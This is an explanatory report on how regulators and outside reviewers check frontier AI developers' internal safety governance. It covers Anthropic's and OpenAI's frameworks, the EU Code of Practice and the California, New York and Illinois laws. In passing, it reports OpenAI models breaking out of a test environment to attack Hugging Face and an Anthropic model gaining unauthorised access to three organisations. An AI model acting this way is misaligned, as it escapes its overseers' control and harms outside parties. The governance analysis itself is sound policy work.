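# External mandates and reviews of AI developers' internal safety governance

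## What are a developer's internal safety functions, and why would outsiders check them?

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety function is the staff who assess and monitor risk, including whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems, or could escape its operators' control. They follow a safety framework, a written policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks and decides whether to proceed. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

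Companies wrote the early frameworks as voluntary policies and judged their own compliance. Lawmakers, officials and outside reviewers now take an interest in the policies and the people who apply them. Their attention may make a safety function independent of the colleagues whose work it judges, or it may only make the function look independent.

### One model, from training to launch

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, is a useful example because the company has published both its test results and its rules for deciding. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which was published with the model and reports the test results, describes how engineers saved "snapshots" at various points in training. They also kept a "helpful-only" version, which shows testers what the model can do without safeguards. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests. Outside evaluators, including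 METR, a research organisation that examines models for dangerous abilities, also tested some versions, and Anthropic used their input in its launch decision.

The developer then has to judge what the test results mean, and it has a lot of discretion because no test directly measures whether a risk is "low". Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also concluded, with "some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

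Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, that choice goes into a risk report. Every three to six months, the company publishes this written argument about how much risk its models pose and why. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, colleagues look for weak points, and trusted outsiders usually comment. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy or develop, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body. However, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models create much of the risk anyway.

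Staff can criticise the draft report, and at least 200 employees receive the final version without redactions. Anyone can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. None of these procedures gives staff a veto, and the policy's list of procedures has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive.

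OpenAI's process is similar. Before employees could use GPT-6 Astra internally, it had to go through an alignment evaluation that could block its use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. For launches, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relies on a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from different departments. The group reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Some of this may have changed since, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

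So at both companies the last word normally belongs to executives, who also have to worry about revenue and about rivals.

### The three lines model

Risk managers in other industries typically divide this sort of work using a standard framework called the three lines model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies it to AI companies. The first line is the operating teams, who make the product and manage its risks day to day. The second line is risk and compliance staff, who provide the operating teams with expertise and also monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which examines how well the other two manage risk, and it reports to the governing body, usually the board.

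Under this model, risk and compliance staff are part of management, and only internal audit is outside it. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) distinguishes a chief risk officer, who reports to the board on how much risk the company is running, from a chief audit executive, who tells the board how far it can trust those reports.

A frontier developer's staff fit this scheme only loosely. The researchers who train a model and the engineers who build its misuse filters are operating teams, while Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group do risk and compliance work. But many safety jobs combine the two. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems until the summer of 2026, oversaw model alignment and reward systems, which shape how a model behaves, as well as the tests that judge whether it is dangerous, according to Stan (2026),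 in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. Anybody in that post evaluates some of their own department's work, so the size of a safety team is not evidence of its independence. A reasonable explanation for this overlap is that the people who understand a model well enough to test it are often the people who helped to make it.

Internal audit is mostly missing at frontier AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve companies, and seven scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, for committing to an "independent internal audit"; Anthropic and G42 each scored 25%. Scores for board oversight were little better. Only OpenAI and Naver, at 90% each, scored above 25% for having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. These grades measure written commitments,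 and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) looked at practice and reached a similar conclusion. Developers commission outside tests of particular models and obtain security certificates, but there is little evidence that anyone gives boards or outsiders assurance, meaning an evidence-based opinion, on how the company as a whole governs risk or whether it follows its framework.

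### What independence consists of

Internal separation means that the safety function does not answer to the people whose work it judges or get its rewards from them. It has several parts, and a company can have some without the others. An outsider with enough access could check each one.

| Part | What a checker would ask | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Does the head of the safety function answer to someone who builds or sells models? | Organisation charts, performance appraisals |
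| Pay | Do bonuses, shares or promotion depend on a launch going ahead? | Contracts, bonus targets |
| Budget and computing power | Who sets them, and can a product team take them away? | Budget decisions, computing time requested and granted |
| Access to information | Can safety staff see full test results, logs and incident reports without the permission of the team concerned? | Access rights, refused requests |
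| Power to delay a launch | Can the safety function hold a model back, and who can overrule it? | Decision records, past delays |
| Protection from dismissal | Who can remove the head of the function or punish an objector? | Contracts, complaints, records of departures |

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) use the theory of control to reach a similar list. A person who is supposed to stop a dangerous decision needs information, authority, independence and time. They want the challenge to come before the decision, from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on approval. They add that a power to stop that "has never been used or tested is a claim, not a fact". Time deserves more attention than it usually gets. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days. A tester who gets the results the night before a release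 has little time to use a right to object.

Anthropic's policy is uneven when measured against the table. It does well on information, because at least 200 employees see the full report. On paper, the Responsible Scaling Officer can hold up a launch, because the officer's duties include approving deployment decisions. The officer also oversees whether the policy's implementation gets enough resources. Anthropic promises to protect people who report possible breaches from retaliation and to send complaints about the officer to at least one board member. It also rules out contract terms that would keep employees from raising safety concerns in public. But the policy's governance section does not address how the company pays the officer or who can remove them. The promise against retaliation is also limited to reports of possible breaches, so it does not cover a tester who thinks a risk estimate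 is too low when everybody has followed the procedure.

Budget can matter as much as formal authority. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A safety team that has to ask the research side for that much computing power depends on the research side, even if it is formally independent. Reporting lines can also change quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief research officer told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Stan, relaying a report in Wired, counted this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

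### Why outsiders would want to check

The company chooses and pays the people who judge its products, and it can move or dismiss them. Outsiders cannot see whether it took their advice. Even a well-argued published risk report may omit that the head of testing disagreed with it. Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between those who carry out a safety framework and nearly everyone else, including the board, senior managers and most employees. An outside check can therefore help people inside the company too.

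A dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team in August 2026 illustrates how little outsiders can see of a developer's internal safety work. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's own models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI replied that the team still existed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody disputed that senior staff in existing teams now handled biological risk, cyber risk and other subjects separately. OpenAI also named the executive in charge of that work for the first time. Reporters and the company could not agree on whether the team existed, and it is much harder to find out whether its former members can still delay a launch.

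Developers can find real problems by checking themselves. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports several lapses in its first year under its framework. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, which can make a model look weaker than it is. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that rushed tests are worse. These judgments may be right, and few companies publish such lapses, but the same company wrote the rule, broke it, judged the risk of breaking it and then relaxed it.

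In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that companies that assess themselves in this way are "checking their own homework", and they doubt that publishing more would solve the problem. Many of the relevant details are confidential for good reasons, and the rest often take an expert to interpret. Giving experts access does not solve the problem either, because developers usually grant it through private contracts and can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and how much of it the public can read.

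### Four kinds of intervention

Outsiders can try to change this in four ways. *Rules on structure* set out how a company should divide responsibility. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, for example, calls for signatories to assign responsibility for providing assurance. *Disclosure duties* require a company to publish its framework and findings. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet a California law of this type. In a *compliance review*, outsiders check whether the company did what its framework requires. In an *adequacy review*, they judge whether the framework, or a risk argument made under it, is good enough.

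Anthropic's late tests show the difference between compliance and adequacy reviews, which people often confuse. A compliance reviewer would have caught the three-day delay. An adequacy reviewer would ask whether three months was a sensible interval between tests, and whether it was sensible to extend it to six. After that change, a compliance reviewer would find nothing wrong with a test in month five. A company can therefore pass every compliance review by promising little. Adequacy reviewers can assess the promise itself, but they have no settled standard to apply, and two competent reviewers may disagree.

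Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, the company commissions a third party to check its main procedural commitments, with a focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Outside experts may also review the strength of a risk report's reasoning and publish their disagreements. This adequacy review is compulsory when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the conclusion. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the bar is very high. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the company's choice of reviewers.

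Neither kind of reviewer can halt a launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but the company may then proceed anyway. Homewood and colleagues also reserve "review" for checks against standards that a company has usually set for itself, and "audit" for more formal checks that are often legally required. Much of what companies now commission is review in this sense.

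All four differ from testing a model's abilities, the kind of outside scrutiny that developers most readily commission. METR tested the model underlying Claude Fable 5.1 and agreed with Anthropic that its capacity to automate AI research posed a low risk. That finding is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't show whether any employee objected to the launch or how the chief executive handled an objection. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating one tested component as a stand-in for the whole organisation, since harm can arise from weak security or from using a model inside the company before release. To learn about those things, a reviewer has to read decision records and talk to staff.

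## What separation does the EU Code of Practice ask for?

Judging whether a company's safety staff are independent requires looking at how the company divides responsibility for risk. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how that division should look. Under the Code, the executive who monitors severe risk must not also run research or product development. But a company can lawfully do without this separation because of how the Code relates to the law behind it.

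### From the AI Act to the Code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act legally requires companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Systemic risk is the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Article 55 does not specify who inside the company should do this work or whom they should answer to.

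The European Commission, the EU's executive body, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code, which took nine months. The rules on internal roles are in the safety and security chapter. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reproduces the text on its web page *Safety & Security Chapter*, along with a statement by the lead drafters. The drafters assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

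Signing the Code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can show they meet the Act's requirements either by using the Code or by other appropriate methods. A company that refuses to sign still has all the duties in Article 55 and has to convince the Commission that it fulfils them. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, and Meta had publicly refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the only chapter relevant to this section.

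The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Nobody could enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when the Commission, through its AI Office, gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

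The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change that timetable. It postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on the original date, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms.

The AI Office enforces the Act, not the Code. A signatory that ignores the Code's rules on internal roles loses an easy way of showing compliance. But to fine the company, the office would still have to argue that it had broken the Act, and Article 55 contains nothing about internal roles.

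### Who does what under Commitment 8

Commitment 8 of the Code is about allocating responsibility for systemic risk. Under its Measure 8.1, signatories must clearly define four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The last three correspond to the three lines model, with the board's oversight above them.

Signatories have to spread these responsibilities over five levels of the organisation, as suits their structure. The levels are the board or another suitable independent body, the executives, the operational teams and, "if available", internal and external assurance providers.

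This basic requirement leaves a lot open. The measure then sets out a specific arrangement, and a company that adopts all of it is presumed to have fulfilled the measure.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it for the presumption to apply | Version for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body | A single board member |
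| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or product | No separate version |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the people who manage the risks | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run those activities | At least one executive with this task; the text does not repeat the ban on running research or product |
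| Assurance | Telling the board whether the company's processes are adequate | A chief audit executive or similar, with an internal audit function "or equivalent" and outside assurance "as appropriate" | The board periodically assesses the processes, for example by approving the company's own assessment |

The condition on the monitoring executive is the strictest of these. A head of research can own risk, and under this arrangement should, because whoever creates a danger should have to manage it. But the same person cannot also check the result. The monitoring role expressly includes conducting risk assessments, so it covers the tests and estimates that a launch decision is based on. On an ordinary reading, a company that puts all its risk assessment under its head of research cannot rely on the presumption.

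The condition limits an executive's other duties but does not specify whom they report to. A chief risk officer could satisfy it while reporting to a chief executive who is impatient to launch and receiving a bonus tied to revenue. One such executive is also enough, so a company could appoint a chief risk officer with a small staff while most of the people who understand its models still work for the research side.

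The assurance condition may be harder for companies to meet. The presumption requires an internal audit function or an equivalent, which most frontier developers appear to lack, so many of them would probably have to set up a new department. A company that relies only on the basic measure doesn't need to do this, because that measure includes internal assurance providers in the allocation only if the company already has them.

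The lighter version for smaller companies removes most of the separation, though it makes sense for a start-up that can't afford an audit department. At a small company, the executive who monitors risk may be the head of research, and the board may count as having assessed the company's processes by approving a document that the same executive wrote. Staff numbers and turnover determine which companies qualify, but neither is a good guide to how dangerous a model is.

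### Resources, culture and retaliation

Measure 8.2 requires management to oversee the allocation of people, money, information and computing power to everyone with responsibility for systemic risk. An executive with that responsibility but no staff could do little. Computing power is a useful inclusion because testers who can't run a model for long enough may underestimate the model. An appendix to the Code adds that evaluation teams need enough computing power for long runs and repeats. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests, about a quarter of the usual gap between major releases.

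But the Code only requires the resources to be "appropriate". It does not set a minimum or reserve any for the safety function, and the executives who oversee the allocation may want the same chips to train the next model.

Under Measure 8.3, signatories are to promote a "healthy risk culture", and the measure lists seven examples of what would indicate one. For instance, leaders explain the safety framework to staff, staff can challenge decisions about risk, and staff report in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. Another example is that the company's incentives, and the "sufficient independence" it gives its risk assessors, encourage unbiased assessment. No other part of Commitment 8 covers how a company rewards its risk assessors, and because the list joins its examples with "and/or", a signatory may not have to meet this one.

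The same list includes protection against retaliation. It covers people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe, and it rules out dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad appraisals and a hostile working environment. It doesn't cover a tester who argues against a launch inside the company and never contacts a regulator. The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, had made non-retaliation a separate commitment, so the final version weakened its status.

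EU whistleblower law applies regardless of the Code. The lead drafters thought existing legal protection had gaps and recommended that the AI Office open a dedicated reporting channel. The Office has since done so, and people who work with AI providers can now report suspected violations through a secure tool, according to the European Commission.

### How firmly the wording binds

A developer can avoid the separation rule in three ways. It can decline to sign the Code. It can sign but divide the roles differently, because the four conditions only create a presumption and the measure itself requires clear responsibilities that suit the company. It can also claim the presumption but argue for a looser reading of the conditions, since signatories have to meet them "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models".

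The qualifiers have some content, because the Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, and signatories agree to read the whole text with that purpose in mind. A company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that it needs less separation than the Code describes. Companies that want to avoid a dispute with the regulator therefore have a reason to adopt the full arrangement, even though nobody can force them to.

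A more serious weakness is that the Code gives the monitoring executive no express veto and no right to take a disagreement to the board. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, but the Code does not specify who makes that determination. A chief executive could listen to a chief risk officer's objection, decide that the risk is acceptable and launch the model without breaching the measure.

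Before launch, signatories to the Code must write a Model Report for the AI Office that justifies why the risks are acceptable and describes how the company decided to proceed. They must also keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessment and show it to the office on request. Signatories have to state whether input from outsiders informed the decision, but they don't have to report internal objections. A company could therefore describe its process accurately without mentioning that its chief risk officer had opposed the result.

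Under Measure 1.3 of the Code, a signatory must also assess its safety framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that it isn't following it. The assessment covers both kinds of review distinguished in section one. To review adequacy, the company considers whether its processes suit its current models and those it expects over the next year. To review adherence, it lists each departure from the framework, which would include Anthropic's late tests. It also gives the reasons for each departure and makes a plan if more are likely.

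However, the company may carry out the assessment itself, and Measure 1.3 doesn't require the assessor to be independent of the staff who run the framework. Signatories must send the AI Office unredacted copies of their frameworks and any updates within five business days, but the Code has no similar rule for the assessments. The assurance role doesn't fully make up for this, because its wording covers whether the company's processes are adequate but not whether anyone follows them.

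### What the Code asks of outside evaluators

The Code is stricter about outsiders who test models. It calls them "independent external" and defines the term as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" or on its subsidiaries and associates. They must also reach their conclusions free from the company's control, with contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom. The definition sets no threshold for financial dependence. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer would presumably not qualify, while one that charges an occasional fee might.

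Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have outside evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of evaluating models and good information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. The company must give them similar access, time and computing power to its own testers, including, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It may not store or analyse their inputs to the model, or the model's outputs, without the evaluators' express permission.

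One of the two exemptions lets a company skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that has already been through the process or that was on the market before the Code. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The company makes this comparison itself, but its most capable model yet should fail the benchmark condition, so the exemption mostly concerns less capable models.

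The other exemption applies if a company searches early for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must justify the absence of outside testing in its Model Report. This exemption is reasonable when there are few qualified testers, but it gives a company little reason to help increase their number.

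After launch, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules of conduct, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

All of this concerns the model. Commitment 8 does not use the defined term "independent external" and calls the outsiders who might check a company's governance "external assurance providers". The Code therefore sets no express independence test for a third-party auditor of the safety function, although it sets one for an evaluator who tests the model for biological risk. The March 2025 draft would have committed signatories to obtaining independent external assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, but the final version kept only the evaluations.

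The Commission has a more concrete test for experts it appoints to evaluate models on its behalf. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and what contracts the expert has had with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert. The AI Office has also held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

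### How three signatories divide the roles

Every signatory's safety framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for systemic risk. The AI Office sees the complete document, but the public may get only a summary, so outsiders have to infer the allocation from what companies choose to publish.

OpenAI has a board committee that oversees safety decisions, which fits the Code's condition on oversight. Its Safety Advisory Group does much of the work that the Code calls support and monitoring. But the group's members lead different departments, and the Code calls for an executive with no responsibility for research or product. The safety teams now report to a vice-president whose title covers both research and safety, which the presumption keeps separate. OpenAI may have given the formal monitoring role to another executive. If not, it would have to defend its arrangement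 under the looser wording of the basic measure.

At Anthropic, the nearest equivalent to the monitoring executive is the Responsible Scaling Officer, who has a say over deployment, a power the Code does not require. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. He took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder with a senior technical post. A chief science officer may be "responsible for" research in the Code's sense, depending on what the post involves. If it includes running the research that produces new models, the same person could not fill the monitoring role under the presumption. For oversight, Anthropic can point to its board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, because the Code accepts a suitable independent body in place of a board committee.

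Microsoft comes closest to what the Code asks for on assurance, because it has committed to an internal audit. It is a large, long-established company whose auditors already do plenty of other work, so adding AI risk to their duties is easier than creating an audit department at a younger developer.

The Code's clearest contribution to independence is the separation of monitoring from research, but this separation is hard to find in what OpenAI and Anthropic have published. None of this shows that any of the three developers is in breach of the Code. The version that the AI Office holds could contain a fuller allocation of responsibilities for each of them, and each is free to use another arrangement.

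### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has three powers of increasing severity, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The first is to request documents and information. The Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" with the company, as the European Commission's *Article 91* explains, and a formal request must state its legal basis, purpose and a deadline. If a company fails to answer, the Commission can issue a further request and then fine the company.

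Officials can also evaluate a model themselves. The July 2026 regulation allows them to ask for as much access as the company's own employees have, including to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They can require the company to switch off logging so that it can't see what they test. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, the European Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The company's monitoring executive has no comparable power under the Code.

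The office used its first power quickly. On 24 August 2026 it sent formal requests to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told reporters that some of the questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they monitor use after release and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

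The companies under scrutiny include OpenAI, because of the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic, because one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. By early December the Commission had imposed no fine. It was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

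The cases may settle how much of a company's internal work the Act covers. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts pre-release testing outside the AI Office's powers. Signatories to the Code, however, agree to manage risk throughout a model's life, including during development. If the lawyers are right, the office could have trouble enforcing any requirements that apply before release, when a safety function has most of its chances to intervene.

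The office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's lead drafters had endorsed a call for 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 across all the teams implementing the Act. Thirty-six people might be enough to read the reports of 5 to 15 companies, but checking whether a chief risk officer is independent requires interviews and internal records, which take much longer to work through. The questions Virkkunen has publicly described concern security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use. She has not mentioned asking any company who monitors its risks or what else that person is in charge of.

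## What do US state laws require, and what would a federal law change?

Unlike the drafters of the EU's Code, US lawmakers have mostly let companies decide how to divide responsibility for risk. California, New York and Illinois require the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes their internal governance. None of the three states specifies whom a company's safety staff must report to. But from 2028, Illinois will require each company to hire an outside auditor, who must examine how much authority the company gives the people in charge of carrying out its framework.

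### Three similar laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws "very similar" in scope and substance, apart from Illinois's audit requirement.

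All three laws apply to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The laws also define catastrophic risk the same way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

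| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| Internal governance | Company describes its practices | Company describes its practices "in detail" | Company describes its practices |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
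| Anonymous internal channel for safety staff | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A framework has to cover ten subjects, including internal governance. The wording of the amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), is typical. It requires a company to describe how it handles "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". A company could meet this requirement by explaining that its head of research approves every launch. It doesn't need any of the posts or committees in the EU Code's model arrangement. New York's law also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting and publication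 requirements. The office could use this power to ask companies whom their safety staff report to, but it would struggle to use it to change those reporting lines.

The laws get most of their force from requiring companies to comply with their own frameworks. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve some risk reports. A few years ago, executives who skipped that step would have broken only company policy, but now they could also break state law. However, a company can change its framework at any time, even to drop an inconvenient promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A legal duty to keep promises also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them, especially about who can stop a launch.

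Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The ban also covers statements outside official documents. If an executive told reporters that the safety team had backed a launch when the team's head had objected, the attorney general could treat this as a misleading statement about risk management. An executive who didn't mention the objection probably wouldn't violate the ban. In New York and Illinois, the ban covers every frontier developer, but the fines apply only to large ones.

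Those fines are small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 3%. Only the state attorney general can enforce the developers' duties, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A member of the public who suspects that a company has ignored its own framework can't sue.

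### Protection for safety staff

California and Illinois specially protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This is close to a legal definition of the safety function. A developer may not use contracts to prevent these employees from disclosing information, or retaliate against them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk.

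The state laws protect employees who report a concern to the authorities, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate the problem, whereas the EU Code's example of non-retaliation covers only people who give information to the authorities. The broader coverage is useful because safety staff normally raise a concern inside the company first. But like Anthropic's own policy, the laws may not cover a tester who only thinks a risk estimate is too low, since that tester may have no violation to report and no way to show a specific danger.

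Large developers in both states must also give covered employees an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. Safety staff can therefore reach the board without going through the head of research, a route the EU Code does not expressly give them. This route may be slow, and at the current pace of releases, a quarterly report could easily reach directors after the launch it concerns.

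The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does little to enforce its requirement for this channel. The act doesn't list failure to provide one among the violations that carry a fine, and the yearly audit covers a different section. Employees have some protection under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which now forbids retaliation against anyone, covered employee or not, who reports a violation of the AI law in good faith.

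The Illinois act also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts from public-records requests any employee report "made under Section 30", but the rules on employee reports are in section 20, not section 30. A court would probably work out what the legislature meant, but a tester deciding whether to contact the state might prefer not to rely on that.

New York has neither the channel nor the special protection for whistleblowers. Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act did protect them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

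### How the audit requirement reached Illinois

Illinois's audit clause closely resembles one in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required yearly third-party audits from 2026. It would also have required developers to put senior staff in charge of compliance, and auditors to assess how much power those staff had. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings.

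Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, tried again with SB 53. The July 2025 version still required audits, but only from 2030, and legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill that September. The initial proposal for the RAISE Act also required audits, MultiState notes, but the requirement was gone by January 2026, when legislators introduced a replacement text based largely on California's law.

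In February 2025, Illinois Representative Daniel Didech proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, which would have required an auditor to report each year on whether a developer had complied with its own safety protocol (Illinois General Assembly, 2025). That bill did not pass, but SB 315 passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk SLG. Its audit clause, section 10(d), has the same wording in the signed law as in the version the Illinois General Assembly engrossed when the bill left its first chamber.

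### What the Illinois auditor does

A large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Section 10 requires the developer to follow its framework, publish transparency reports and avoid false statements, so the audit mainly covers compliance rather than the adequacy of the framework.

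The company chooses the auditor, but neither may have a "financial interest" in the other. The company can pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. These rules exclude an auditor who owns shares in the company. It is less clear whether they exclude one who also sells it consulting services, because the act doesn't define "financial interest". If the company dislikes the report, it can hire a different auditor the following year.

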